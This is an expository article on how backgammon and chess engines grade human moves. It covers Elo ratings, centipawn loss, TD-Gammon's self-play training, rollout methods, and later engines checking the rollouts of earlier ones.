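# Game engines as measures of human skill in backgammon and chess

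## What it means to grade a move with an engine

A game engine is a computer program that evaluates positions in a game and chooses moves. Programmers built the first backgammon and chess engines as opponents, and for decades people mainly wanted to know whether an engine could beat a strong human. The best engines now can in both games, and players mostly use them to review finished games. The engine compares each move in the game record with the move it ranks highest and reports the difference as a number. Researchers have used these numbers to rank world chess champions who never played each other, and people have also used them as evidence in cheating accusations.

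A reference standard is what a human decision is compared with to grade it. Today it is usually an engine's output, which in most positions is an estimate. How well that estimate can substitute for the correct answer depends partly on the game.

Chess is a game without chance. Two players move in turn, each trying to trap the other's king, and the game ends in a win, a loss or a draw.

In backgammon, a race with dice, each player moves fifteen checkers in opposite directions around a board of 24 narrow triangles, called points, and then takes them off the board, which is called bearing off. Two dice set the distances, and the player chooses which checkers to move. Two or more checkers on a point block the opponent from landing there. An opponent who lands on a lone checker "hits" it and sends it back to the start. The winner collects double if the loser has not yet borne off a checker (a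 gammon), and triple in a rarer case, itself called a backgammon. Before rolling, a player may also use the doubling cube to offer to double the stake, and the opponent must either accept, gaining the sole right to make the next double, or concede the game at the current stake. The number of points won or lost therefore varies from game to game, and the equity of a position is the number a player can expect to win or lose from it, per unit of stake. Anthon's *GNU Backgammon Manual*, the guide to a free backgammon engine, gives the example that at a dollar a point, an equity of +0.4 is worth forty cents on average.

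### Grading by results

The older way to measure a player ignores the moves and counts wins. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), does this with a system that Arpad Elo devised, in which every player carries a rating and the difference between two ratings predicts the score. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, the expected score per game is

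E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

When a player rated 2500 faces one rated 2300, D is 200, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, and the stronger player's E is 1/1.316, or 0.76. After the game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − E), where K is 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. The stronger player gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 2.6 for a draw or 7.6 for a defeat.

The formula predicts a player's expected score, but not how often the player wins, draws or loses. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, reports that a 2500 player with the white pieces beats a 2300 player 69.3% of the time, draws 17.3% and loses 13.4%, for a score of 0.78. The model he then fits to more than seven million tournament games gives roughly 60%, 33% and 7% for the same pairing, for a score of 0.76. The scores are close, but the second draw rate is nearly double the first. The formula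 also ignores who moves first. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, applied it to about 2.1 million games and found that White scored 0.04 points per game more than predicted, an advantage worth about 35 rating points.

A larger problem than these small flaws is that a result mixes skill with other things, most obviously luck. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, rated the players of many games with a version of Elo's method and estimated how often a player one standard deviation better than an opponent should win. The figure was 72.9% for chess and 53.6% for backgammon. At those rates, the better player needs three chess games to have at least a 75% chance of winning the majority, compared with 89 backgammon matches. The backgammon data came from a single online gaming site and the chess data from a large tournament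 database, so differences between the two groups of players may explain some of the gap, though hardly all of it.

Rating gains also depend on the opponent's strength. FIDE used to treat any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400, so a grandmaster gained 0.8 of a rating point for every win over a far weaker player, as ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains. FIDE now counts the full difference for players rated 2650 and above, so a 2650 player gains nothing for beating a 1900 player.

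Rating engines accurately also takes many games. The developers of Stockfish, the strongest widely used chess engine, give the example of a match between two engines that ends with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. Elo's formula turns this convincing victory into a lead of only about 60 points, and measuring the small differences between top engines usually takes tens of thousands of games. Nobody can place Stockfish precisely on the human scale until a human has taken at least a handful of wins and draws from it.

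### Grading by decisions

An engine can instead grade each choice by evaluating the best move available and subtracting its evaluation of the move played. The difference is the error, and the average error over a game or a career measures the player's skill. One game supplies dozens of observations instead of a single result. In backgammon the method also removes most of the luck, since both moves start from the same position with the same roll. GNU Backgammon reports luck separately, as the equity after the best play of the actual roll minus the average over all possible rolls.

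Anthon works through an opening roll of 4-2. The engine's first choice, with an equity of +0.180, moves one checker from the eighth point and one from the sixth to the fourth, making a new block. Its second choice, with an equity of +0.052, advances a checker from the far end of the board and another from the thirteenth point. Choosing the second play is an error of 0.127 (the manual subtracts before rounding), or 127 millipoints (thousandths of a point). At a dollar a point, that error costs almost thirteen cents each time.

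The evaluations in this example look two plies ahead, where a ply is one player's turn. GNU Backgammon calls an evaluation with no lookahead 0-ply, while the rival programs Snowie and eXtreme Gammon call it 1-ply, so they would call the search used here 3-ply. With no lookahead, GNU Backgammon puts the gap between the two plays at 0.143, so 16 millipoints of the player's error depend on how far ahead the engine looks.

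Chess engines evaluate positions in centipawns, hundredths of a pawn, and the matching average is the average centipawn loss, or average difference. *VAM* (2026), which measures how well a language model plays chess, uses a typical method. It runs Stockfish for about a second per move, to a depth of 20 plies, subtracts the evaluation after the move from the evaluation before it, and replaces any negative result with zero. A perfect engine would never produce a negative result, since no move can improve on the best one, but Stockfish searches the two positions separately and may score the move played above the move it had ranked first. *Zugwise* (2026), which uses an engine to help a computer read handwritten chess scoresheets, sets negative losses to zero for the same reason.

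A player's average error also depends on which moves are counted. GNU Backgammon divides the player's total error by the number of decisions that offered a real choice, while Snowie 4 divides it by all the moves of both players. Across about 300 matches, GNU Backgammon's method gave a figure 1.4 times as high as Snowie's, on average, for the same play.

### Where the reference values come from

The game value of a position is its outcome when both sides play perfectly, and for a few positions it is known exactly. For chess positions with seven pieces or fewer, computers have worked it out backwards from checkmate and stored it in databases called tablebases. In backgammon, once both players are bearing off and few enough checkers remain, GNU Backgammon looks up the exact winning chances in a similar database. Exact values cover only the end of a game, and they assume perfect play, so a chess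 move that leaves a human defender only one difficult way to draw scores the same as a move that makes the draw easy.

For the rest of a backgammon game, the most trusted standard is the rollout, in which the engine plays a position to the end many times with different dice and averages the results. The average has random error because the dice vary. Anthon imagines 100 trials that produce 53 plain wins, 31 plain losses, 9 gammon wins, 6 gammon losses and one backgammon win. The average is +0.31, with a standard error of about 0.12. (The manual gives +0.26 and 0.06, which do not follow from these counts.) An error of 0.12 is far too large to distinguish two plays 20 millipoints apart. With 1,296 trials the standard error falls to about 0.03, and GNU Backgammon has statistical methods that reduce it further.

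More trials do not reduce systematic error, which comes from the engine's own misjudgements. The engine plays both sides of a rollout, so the result shows how the position turns out between two copies of that engine. Gerald Tesauro, who wrote the backgammon engine TD-Gammon, noted in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that the program's equity estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, yet it chose moves at master level. He explained that the candidate plays all start from one position and lead to similar ones, so the engine misjudges them by about the same amount and the errors cancel when one equity is subtracted from another. The ranking of moves and the size of a player's error are therefore more reliable than the equity itself. The cancellation should be weakest where two plays lead to very different kinds of game. It also helps less with doubling decisions,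 which depend on whether the equity clears a fixed threshold, and Tesauro reported that rollouts by weaker programs were less reliable there.

A chess engine searches by trying its own moves, then the opponent's replies, then its own replies to those, and it evaluates each position where it stops. It then works back to the move that leaves it best off against the strongest defence. Depth is, in principle, the number of plies searched. An exhaustive search to depth 9 would find every forced mate in five moves, but the number of positions grows so quickly that engines prune the branches that look poor. The Stockfish developers estimate that at depth 50 their program follows about 1.5 moves per ply, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. As a result, it sometimes overlooks a short mate that an exhaustive search would have found at a lower depth. In backgammon, the dice make deep search impractical.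 There are 21 distinct rolls and about 20 legal plays for each, so every further ply multiplies the number of positions by about 420. Backgammon engines therefore look only a few turns ahead and depend on the accuracy of their evaluations.

The other source of error is a chess engine's evaluation of the positions where its search ends. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, doubted that chess would ever have a "simple and exact evaluating function" and proposed an approximate one. The traditional starting point, described in lecture notes from the University of Vermont, is to add up the pieces, counting nine for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. Stockfish has evaluated positions with a neural network alone since version 16.1, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of how language models judge chess positions. Its "pawn"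 is now a unit of winning chances. An evaluation of 1.00 means that Stockfish wins half the time against an equally strong copy of itself at a set speed, and 0.00 means a draw almost every time.

### Equity against win, draw or loss

Tesauro pointed out a difference between the two games that affects every grade an engine gives. Under perfect play, a backgammon position is worth some average number of points, which can take almost any value between −3 and +3 times the stake and shifts by small amounts as the position changes. In chess, the perfect evaluation function has only three values, which Hsu (2025) lists in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* as 1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one.

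So the 127 millipoints in the opening example are a real loss, provided the engine has estimated them correctly. Every backgammon error matters, however small. An error of two millipoints loses two thousandths of a stake on average, even if no practical rollout could detect it. If the outcome is already certain, the equities are equal and the error is zero.

In a level chess position, an engine might score the best move at 0.00 and the move played at −0.50, an error of 50 centipawns. If the new position is still a draw with best play, which is quite likely on Stockfish's scale, the game value is still 0 and the player has lost nothing against a perfect opponent. If the new position is a loss with best play, the player has lost half a point, but the error is still 50 centipawns.

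Counting pieces can also miss a real error. Suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. White wins by moving the king to d6 or f6. If the king retreats to d5 instead, Black moves to d7 and holds the draw. The retreat loses half a point, but counting pieces doesn't reveal the error because White is one pawn ahead either way. A modern engine would easily catch this error, but nobody can check whether it catches equivalent ones in a middlegame with thirty pieces.

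Chess analysts have come to read an engine's evaluation as a forecast of the result. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), which tests language models as chess commentators, converts centipawns into an estimated winning chance with a curve taken from the chess site Lichess. On that curve, slipping from 0.00 to −1.00 lowers the winning chance by about nine percentage points, while slipping from +9.00 to +8.00 lowers it by less than two. This fixes the worst flaw of raw centipawns, which count the two slips equally. It also gives half-pawn errors a meaning, since they do shift the odds between fallible players. But the forecast depends on who is playing, unlike the position's value under perfect play. The cut-offs for grading moves are also debatable. The same study threw out 60 of its 325 positions because the move had lowered the winning chance by between 10 and 20 percentage points, a range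 where human annotators routinely disagree with the engine, often for sound practical reasons.

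## TD-Gammon and the computer rollout

A rollout is only as good as the engine that plays out the games, and until the early 1990s backgammon players had no engine they trusted to do this. TD-Gammon was the first that experts came to trust in almost all positions. Gerald Tesauro wrote it at IBM to study how a program can learn from a reward that arrives only at the end of a long series of choices. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, had learned by imitating a database of expert games, and it won the backgammon event at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. But a program that copies experts also copies their mistakes, and Tesauro noted that experts had recently abandoned many beliefs that nearly all of them once held.

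### Learning by self-play

TD-Gammon is a neural network that takes in numbers describing the board, passes them through a layer of intermediate "hidden" units, and outputs an estimate of how the game will end. *TD-Gammon*, a set of lecture slides from TU Chemnitz, describes the basic version's input, which has 198 numbers. Each of the 24 points has four numbers for white checkers and four for black, 192 in all. In each group of four, the first switches on if there is at least one checker, the second if there are at least two, and the third if there are at least three, while the fourth grows with any beyond that. A lone checker and a block therefore produce clearly different inputs. The remaining six numbers cover hit checkers waiting to re-enter, checkers already borne off, and whose turn it is.

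Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The output units do the same with the hidden units' values. The network stores everything it learns in the weights.

Tesauro gave the network four outputs, the probabilities of a plain win and of a gammon for each side. He left out backgammons, which count triple, because they are so rare. If the outputs are 45% for a plain win by White, 12% for a White gammon, 35% for a plain win by Black and 8% for a Black gammon, White's equity is 0.45 + 2 × 0.12 − 0.35 − 2 × 0.08, or +0.18.

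Training starts with random weights. On each turn the network scores every legal play of the roll, makes the one with the highest score, and then adjusts its weights by a rule called TD(λ), for "temporal difference":

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k from 1 to t.

Here w stands for the weights, and α is a small constant that sets how far they move at each step. Y(t) is one of the network's outputs at turn t, and the bracket is the change in that output from one turn to the next. If the network puts White's chance of a plain win at 0.50 and a turn later at 0.40, the bracket is −0.10, and the earlier estimate now looks too high. The gradient ∇Y(k) gives the direction to move each weight to raise the estimate for position k. Multiplying it by a negative number reverses that direction, which lowers the estimate.

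The factor λ^(t−k) sets how much of the correction reaches earlier positions. With λ at 0.5, the latest position gets the full correction, the one before it half, and the one before that a quarter. With λ at 0 only the latest position counts, and with λ at 1 all of them count equally. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y(t+1), and this is the only information that comes from outside the network. On every other turn, the network moves its current estimate towards its next one.

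A game between random players can last thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 between humans. Still, within a few thousand games the network had learned to hit, play safe and build blocks. These habits need only a fixed bonus or penalty for each feature of the board. The network took tens of thousands of games to learn judgements that depend on context. For example, the seventh point is a valuable block early on but a liability once the other checkers are home. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units, given only the board position, played about as well as Neurogammon.

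Tesauro then created version 1.0 by adding Neurogammon's hand-made features to the input, such as the strength of a blockade and the chance of being hit. All later versions kept these features. The engine later used to grade humans thus contained some human ideas about what matters in a position, but nobody had specified which moves were good. Training did not include the doubling cube. For doubling decisions, Tesauro fed the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

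He thought the dice helped the method work, because they force self-play into a wide range of positions. Without them, a program can settle on a terrible strategy that seems sound only because its opponent follows it too, as researchers had found in checkers and Go. Programmers still train backgammon engines by self-play, and *PureTD* (2026) surveys several of these engines. The developer of one switched to copying GNU Backgammon's evaluations of 22.5 million positions after his self-play networks stopped improving.

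### Results against experts

Tesauro tested each version against leading players, and the program lost every series by a small margin.

| Program | Opponents | Games | Net points | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0, 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel, Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| Version 2.0, 1992 | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| Version 2.1, by 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
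| 1998 match | Malcolm Davis | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

Version 2.0 had trained for much longer than version 1.0 and also looked ahead. For each candidate play, it found the opponent's best reply to each of the 21 possible rolls and averaged the results. Tesauro called this a 2-ply search, which is 1-ply in GNU Backgammon's count. According to Tech Monitor, the program won 19 of its 38 games at the World Cup, so it lost seven points overall because its losses were larger on average than its wins. The 1998 figure comes from *TD Gammon*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the program, which adds that a single doubling blunder lost it 32 points.

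There are too few games to show the steady progress that the column of results suggests. In Anthon's example from the previous section, the standard error was 0.12 after 100 trials, so a single game without the cube has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. This gives a standard error of 0.17 for the first series and 0.19 for the third, and the cube makes both larger. The improvement of 0.23 between the two series is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is at least 0.25. Jellyfish, a commercial engine with a similar design, played 300 games against each of two top players in 1997. One player finished 58 points ahead of it and the other finished 58 points behind.

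Experts judged TD-Gammon's strength mostly from its moves. Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that version 1.0 was 0.20 to 0.25 points a game weaker than the best humans and that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of them. Kit Woolsey, rated among the world's ten best players, went through dozens of its games and rolled out all the difficult decisions. He concluded that its positional judgement was "far better than mine", though he could still outplay it in some technical positions, such as bringing checkers home past an enemy block.

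### How a rollout works

To compare two plays, an analyst has the engine roll out the position after each and judges the play with the higher average result to be better. Each trial from the middle of a game lasts another 25 to 30 turns.

Zare (2002), in *Rollouts*, breaks the result of each trial into parts:

final equity = initial equity + net luck + net skill.

The analyst wants to know the initial equity. Net luck averages out over many trials. Net skill is the difference between what the two sides lose through mistakes. Because one engine plays both sides, this difference is close to zero when their decisions are equally hard.

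Removing the luck from a rollout takes far more trials than players first assumed. Woolsey described his early rollouts in GammOnLine (2000), an online backgammon magazine. He used Expert Backgammon, a program with hand-written rules that played at a decent intermediate level, to roll out every opening play 1,296 times. For the roll of 4-2, bringing two checkers down from the thirteenth point scored slightly better than the standard play, which makes a block on the fourth point. Over 5,000 trials, the block scored much better.

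GNU Backgammon's evaluations, quoted in the previous section, put the block at least 127 millipoints ahead of every other play. The standard error of the difference between two independent rollouts of 1,296 trials is about 47 millipoints, so luck should reverse a gap that large only about once in 300 comparisons. The gap may have been smaller with Expert Backgammon. Woolsey was also rolling out all the opening rolls, which gave him many chances to get a fluke.

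Most decisions are much closer. Tesauro and Galperin (2025), in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*, a paper from the mid-1990s that appeared online much later, say that candidate plays often differ by about 10 millipoints and that separating them takes 10,000 or more trials per play. Even with 10,000 independent trials each, the worse of two plays 10 millipoints apart would come out ahead more than a quarter of the time.

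Engines therefore use several methods to get more information from each trial, including controlling the dice. With duplicate dice, the engine plays both candidate plays with the same sequence of rolls, so a lucky roll helps both. Woolsey found this useful when a few specific rolls decide the position, but of little use for opening plays, because the games soon diverge and a good roll in one can be bad in the other. Engines can also make every roll come up equally often, so that a run of 1,296 trials covers each of the 36 × 36 combinations of the first two rolls exactly once.

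Variance reduction goes further by subtracting the total luck in each game from its final score. The engine measures the luck of each roll against the average over all possible rolls, as GNU Backgammon does in its luck reports. Woolsey suspected that the method would depend heavily on how accurately the engine estimated luck. Zare answers that poor estimates don't change the average result. The engine calculates the average from the same evaluations, so its luck estimates sum to zero over all the rolls, even when each one is wrong. Poor evaluations only make the method less efficient. Zare estimates that variance reduction cuts the number of trials needed by a factor of ten or more in positions the engine handles well and perhaps three in others.

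Truncation saves time by stopping each game after a few turns and recording the engine's evaluation of the position reached. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that this was at least ten times faster than playing to the end, partly because each trial contains less luck. But it adds a term to Zare's equation for the engine's error in evaluating the position where the game stops, and running more trials does not remove that error.

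Zare showed how misleading a short rollout can be. He ran the same 36-trial rollout five times on a position where a player was considering a double. The estimated equity after doubling ranged from 0.625 to 0.955, and his interpretations ranged from "not quite a double" to "huge double". A run of 1,440 trials gave 0.815, a clear double. The gap between the equities for doubling and waiting varied less than either equity alone, from −0.012 to +0.126, because lucky rolls raised both together.

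### Why wrong evaluations can rank moves correctly

By the same principle, Tesauro argued that similar errors cancel when one equity is subtracted from another. This is how TD-Gammon could play at master level even though its evaluations were often off by a tenth of a point. Suppose two plays are truly worth +0.10 and +0.07, and the engine gives +0.22 and +0.18. Each estimate is more than 0.10 too high, but the engine still picks the right play and measures the gap as 0.04 instead of 0.03.

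The network's errors on two candidate plays are similar because the plays usually differ only in where one or two checkers stand, so most of the network's inputs are identical. In a rollout, an engine that handles some kind of position badly will do so after both plays. Woolsey saw this when he compared Expert Backgammon with a program he had written. The two programs' equities for some simple positions differed by as much as 0.100, but their comparisons between similar plays were generally accurate.

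Tesauro and Galperin's results suggest that rollouts can rank moves well even when the player used in them has surprisingly little skill. They started with a simple network that lost 0.52 points a game to TD-Gammon playing without lookahead. When the network instead chose each move by rolling out the candidates, playing both sides itself, it lost only 0.01 points a game over 5,000 games, with a standard error of about 0.02. A second network, which they had deliberately weakened with random noise, improved from −0.65 to −0.02, and a third, significantly stronger one improved from −0.32 to +0.04.

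These errors do not cancel in doubling decisions, which depend on a single equity. A player who refuses a double loses one point, and accepting doubles the stake, so accepting is right if the equity at the old stake is better than −0.50. Owning the cube also has some value, and Woolsey put the practical limit nearer −0.57. Suppose the true equity is −0.45 but the engine's estimate is 0.10 too low, at −0.55. Under the −0.50 rule, a player who trusts the estimate refuses and loses one point, when accepting would lose 0.90 on average.

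It also fails when two plays lead to different kinds of game, or when one side has all the hard decisions. Zare rolled out a position in which one player was trying to contain a single enemy checker and the opponent had almost nothing to decide, so every mistake hurt the containing player. Jellyfish, which was known to play such positions badly, put that player's equity at 0.464 after 9,000 trials, with a margin of error of 0.004. Another engine, Snowie, gave figures between 0.525 and 0.542 at its deeper settings. Jellyfish's figure was very precise, but only as a measure of how the position goes when Jellyfish plays both sides.

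### The opening slot and Sylvester's 4-4

TD-Gammon's rollouts soon contradicted expert opinion. Players count the points from 24 down to 1 in the direction their checkers travel. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, experts had usually used the 1 to move a checker from the sixth point to the fifth. This play, called the slot, leaves the checker alone, but if the opponent fails to hit it, a second checker can join it next turn to make a strong block. In 1992 Robertie published a TD-Gammon rollout that favoured the split, which uses the 1 to move one of the two checkers on the 24th point to the 23rd. A few top players tried the split and won tournaments, and by 1995 the slot had almost disappeared from tournament play.

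TD-Gammon's estimates for splitting and slotting differed only slightly. *Woolsey-Bagai Match*, the record of a 1994 match between Woolsey and Jeremy Bagai, prints the program's estimates beside each move. For an opening 2-1, it gave the split +0.006 and the slot −0.012. For a 5-1, it gave +0.021 and −0.006. Tournament results could not have confirmed differences of 18 and 27 millipoints. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points per game, it would take about 18,000 games for a gap of 18 millipoints to reach two standard errors.

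Woolsey also saw a possible systematic error. A player whose slot is hit ends up more often in a back game, holding points deep in the opponent's territory while waiting for a late hit, and the engines played the later stages of back games poorly. He thought it quite possible that this weakness was enough to reverse the conclusion about the 2-1. He wondered, too, whether engines favoured races and direct attacks because they played those games best. Bagai described splitting as the older habit, which slotting had replaced as the fashion of the 1970s and 1980s.

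A bigger disagreement involved a 4-4 that Joe Sylvester, then the world's highest-rated player, rolled in the final of the 1988 World Cup. The roll gave him four moves of four points each. He used two to hit an enemy checker on the fourth point and make a block there, and the other two to bring a pair of checkers from the eleventh point to the seventh, making another block. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon made the same first two moves but used the others to advance two checkers from the 21st point to the 17th. Its rollout put this play nearly a tenth of a point ahead. Experts had thought the 21st was the better defensive point and the seventh the better block, so TD-Gammon's play looked wrong on both counts.

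A gap of nearly 0.10 is too large to be luck in a long rollout. The result could still be systematically biased, because the two plays leave different defensive positions and TD-Gammon both proposed the new play and ran the rollout that supported it. However, the rollout played thousands of games to the end, so it tested the network's first judgement instead of repeating it. Tesauro wrote that most experts accepted the result, and that many came to value the 17th point more highly.

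### Grading the Woolsey–Bagai match

Woolsey and Bagai annotated their match independently, and TD-Gammon then analysed every move and listed its three best plays with their estimated equities. In the first game, Bagai had to re-enter a hit checker with a 4-3, and both players still approved of his play afterwards. TD-Gammon estimated its equity at −0.217, against −0.146 for using the whole roll to make a block further up the board, an error of 71 millipoints. Earlier, when Bagai rolled a 2-1, the program's top-ranked play was one that neither player had considered, though it rated Bagai's move only 17 millipoints worse.

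TD-Gammon's evaluation also contradicted a carefully reasoned argument by Woolsey. In the fourth game, Bagai used a 1-1 to make a block on the ninth point. Woolsey thought that almost everyone, including the best players, would do the same, but that it was a mistake because Bagai would have to break the block before it could do any good. He thought Bagai should concentrate on freeing his trapped checker instead. TD-Gammon rated Bagai's move 37 millipoints better than Woolsey's. This is some evidence against Woolsey's argument, but it is the network's estimate, not a rollout result, and it doesn't show which step in his reasoning was wrong.

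In other cases the margins are too small to mean anything, as when one play beat another by 0.464 to 0.463. In the introduction to *Annotated Match*, Woolsey and Bagai caution that the program does less well in technical positions, and that its equities ignore who owns the cube, which particularly affects its doubling advice. At one point, by its estimate, Bagai's position had an equity of 0.443 and was just good enough for a double, but Woolsey thought he was right to wait.

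### Rollouts as a measure of human play

In an appendix to his 1995 article, Tesauro compared three ways of measuring a player's skill. Thousands of automatic games against another program give an accurate score, but one that is hard to translate into human terms. Games against masters take so long that only a few dozen can be played, and the masters' opinions are partly subjective. The third method, which he said was fast becoming the standard among experts, is to roll out the candidate plays for each decision and record how much equity the player's choice lost. He called this "a quantitative and unbiased way of measuring" how well a human or a computer had played.

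Rollout grades track playing strength. Tesauro and Galperin used TD-Gammon to roll out every legal play in about 800 test positions, then scored other players by their average loss per move. TD-Gammon without lookahead lost 0.0120 points, and the simple network that nearly matched it over 5,000 games lost 0.0124. The grades are less dependable for predicting the margin between players. At 25 decisions a game, the weakest network's loss of 0.0665 per move implies that it should lose to TD-Gammon by about 1.4 points a game, but it actually lost by 0.65. The test positions may have been harder than average.

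Rollout estimates of a player's errors are biased even if the engine plays perfectly, because the method treats the play with the highest rollout average as the best one, and the highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high. If two plays are exactly equal and each gets 1,296 independent trials, a player who picks either one has made no mistake, but the rollout will show an average error of 19 millipoints. More trials and variance reduction shrink this effect, but they don't correct for positions the engine misplays, where a human may be marked down for choosing the better move.

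An engine is also likely to grade players well if they evaluate positions as it does. Tesauro and Galperin estimated that the best humans would lose 0.005 to 0.006 per move on their test. A player using truncated TD-Gammon rollouts lost only 0.0018, but Tesauro and Galperin told readers to be "somewhat suspicious" of this result because the same network had produced the grades. A much smaller network, with 10 hidden units instead of 80, also did better than the human estimate, losing 0.0032. That is better evidence, though both networks used the same input features and learning method.

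*TD Gammon* gives rollout grades for both sides of two of the matches. Against Robertie, the program lost 0.163 points a game through checker play and 0.013 through doubling, while he lost 0.188 and 0.081. This put the program 0.093 points a game ahead overall, or less than four points over a 40-game series like the one that version 2.1 lost by a point. Robertie had named doubling as one of the program's few weaknesses, but by the rollout grades his own doubling errors lost about six times as many points. The doubling grades are less reliable than the checker-play grades because they depend on the equities being accurate in absolute terms.

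In the 1998 match, the program lost 0.050 points a game through its checker plays and Davis lost 0.183. Over 100 games, that would give the program a lead of about 13 points, but it lost the match by 8. The 32 points from the doubling blunder more than account for the difference.

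## Backgammon engines graded by their successors

As new backgammon engines replaced TD-Gammon, players could use each one to check the previous one's results. These checks are the best evidence of how wrong a reference standard can be. They have covered both the quick evaluations engines use to grade whole matches and the long rollouts analysts use to settle disputes.

### Snowie against its own rollouts

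Snowie was the leading engine in 2001. In *When God is Wrong*, Woolsey (2001) explained how he used it to review his online matches. Snowie graded every move with a 3-ply evaluation, which looks two turns ahead (2-ply in GNU Backgammon's count). When he doubted an error that Snowie had marked, he had it roll out the position with 72 trials and variance reduction. The margin of error was usually under 50 millipoints. Most of these rollouts agreed with the evaluation, but he published 21 positions in which they disagreed.

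In one of them he had rolled a 4-3 and held an anchor, a pair of checkers on the same point in the opponent's home area, on his 22nd point. He used the 3 to make a block on his third point. With the 4, he could run with one checker from the anchor or keep the anchor and bring another checker to the seventh point. He ran because he was ahead in the race and feared that the two checkers would get stuck. Snowie's evaluation rated running at −0.588 and staying at −0.499, which made his play an error of 89 millipoints. The rollout rated running at −0.488 and staying at −0.599, which made his play better by 111 millipoints.

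If the rollout is right, the evaluation was 100 millipoints too low for one play and 100 too high for the other. Errors on similar plays tend to cancel, but here they added up, because keeping an anchor and breaking it lead to different kinds of game.

Another position involved two primes, walls of consecutive blocks that trap enemy checkers. Woolsey had rolled a 5-2 and could not keep all six blocks of his prime. He moved a checker from the ninth point to cover a lone checker on the second, which left him five blocks in a row. Snowie's evaluation rated a new block on the third point higher, at +0.473 to +0.264, which made Woolsey's play an error of 209 millipoints. In the rollout, Woolsey's play came out ahead, by 0.197 to 0.139. Snowie's evaluation had overvalued his play by 67 millipoints and the other by 334. Each rollout figure has a margin of error of up to 50 millipoints, so Woolsey's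 lead of 58 could be luck, but the rollout rules out a loss of anything near 209.

Woolsey rolled out only the verdicts he doubted and published the ones that changed, so these cases don't show how often Snowie was wrong. This selection also means that luck in such short rollouts probably helped some positions get into his collection. Several of the moves he defended followed principles he had learned from Snowie's verdicts on similar positions, and he could not explain why its evaluation departed from those principles in these cases.

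### Why a rollout favours its own engine

Woolsey warned that his rollouts were biased towards Snowie's original opinion. An engine's evaluation of a position depends partly on how the engine would play from there, and its rollout repeats any mistakes in that play. For example, an engine that undervalues a certain block will rate the play that keeps the block too low. In the rollout it will then give the block up too early, so the play scores worse than it would if the engine played the rest of the game better. A rollout that agrees with its own engine's evaluation is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A reversal is stronger evidence because it goes against the bias.

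A different engine can expose such errors. In *Snowie 4*, Silver used the new version to repeat some of Snowie 3's 3-ply rollouts from the published analysis of a 2001 tournament final. In one early position, a play that split the two rearmost checkers ranked third in Snowie 3's rollout, 34 millipoints behind the best play, but first in Snowie 4's, by 31 millipoints. The margins of error in the new rollout were only 7 or 8 millipoints, so luck probably doesn't explain the 65-millipoint swing. In another position, Woolsey had defended a move against Snowie 3's rollout, and Snowie 4's rollout favored his move by 24 millipoints.

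Snowie 4 also reopened the argument about the opening slot. According to Silver, rollouts by earlier engines had never favoured slotting with a 2-1, but Snowie 4 favoured it at almost every match score. Its makers advertised a much better understanding of back games, which fits Woolsey's suspicion that earlier engines rejected the slot because they played back games badly. Silver, who described himself as a beginner, noted that his comparisons assumed Snowie 4 was right. One of Snowie 4's own rollouts also contradicted its initial evaluation, reducing a tournament player's supposed error from 125 millipoints to 5.

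### Depreli's studies of 2005, 2010 and 2012

Woolsey and Silver picked their examples by hand. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* summarises a more systematic method used by Michael Depreli. He had two engines play each other for 500 games, and several engines then analysed every position. Wherever they disagreed about a move or a double, a rollout determined which choice was best. Each engine's score was the total equity its choices lost, according to the rollouts. Tom Keith explained in a comment on the studies that 500 games were too few to separate engines so close in strength by their results.

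| Study | Players in the 500 games | Positions rolled out | Engine used for the rollouts | Lowest total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Snowie 3.2 and GNU Backgammon 0.12 | 626 | Snowie 3.2, sometimes Snowie 4 | GNU Backgammon 0.14: 11.009 |
| 2010 | Snowie 4 and GNU Backgammon 0.14 | 4,903 | GNU Backgammon | eXtreme Gammon 1: 16.354 |
| 2012 | the 2010 games again | more than 5,000 | eXtreme Gammon 2 | eXtreme Gammon 2: 4.232 |

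The totals of the first two studies are not comparable because the 2005 study counted only positions where an engine erred by more than 29 millipoints, while the 2010 study counted every disagreement.

In 2005 Snowie supplied the reference standard, but GNU Backgammon 0.14 scored better than Snowie 4, which lost 12.531 points, and far better than Snowie 3, which lost 20.256. Jellyfish came last with a loss of 28.674. In 2010 GNU Backgammon supplied the standard, and its best setting lost 29.094 points while eXtreme Gammon (XG) lost 16.354. Since a rollout favours the engine that runs it, these wins under a rival's standard are more convincing than wins under the winner's own standard would have been.

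Looking further ahead did not always improve the score. In 2010 GNU Backgammon lost 1.670 points through wrong doubles at 2-ply and 10.276 at 3-ply, by its own count of plies. The summary advises users to set GNU Backgammon to an even number of plies for doubling decisions.

For the 2012 study, volunteers rolled the positions out again with XG2, which played better than GNU Backgammon and ran each rollout until its margin of error fell below 5 millipoints. The new rollouts were used to measure how much the 2010 rollouts' top choice lost in each position. Those choices lost 6.339 points in total, 5.488 on checker plays and 0.851 on doubling decisions, although the GNU Backgammon rollouts had taken six months and been treated as correct in 2010.

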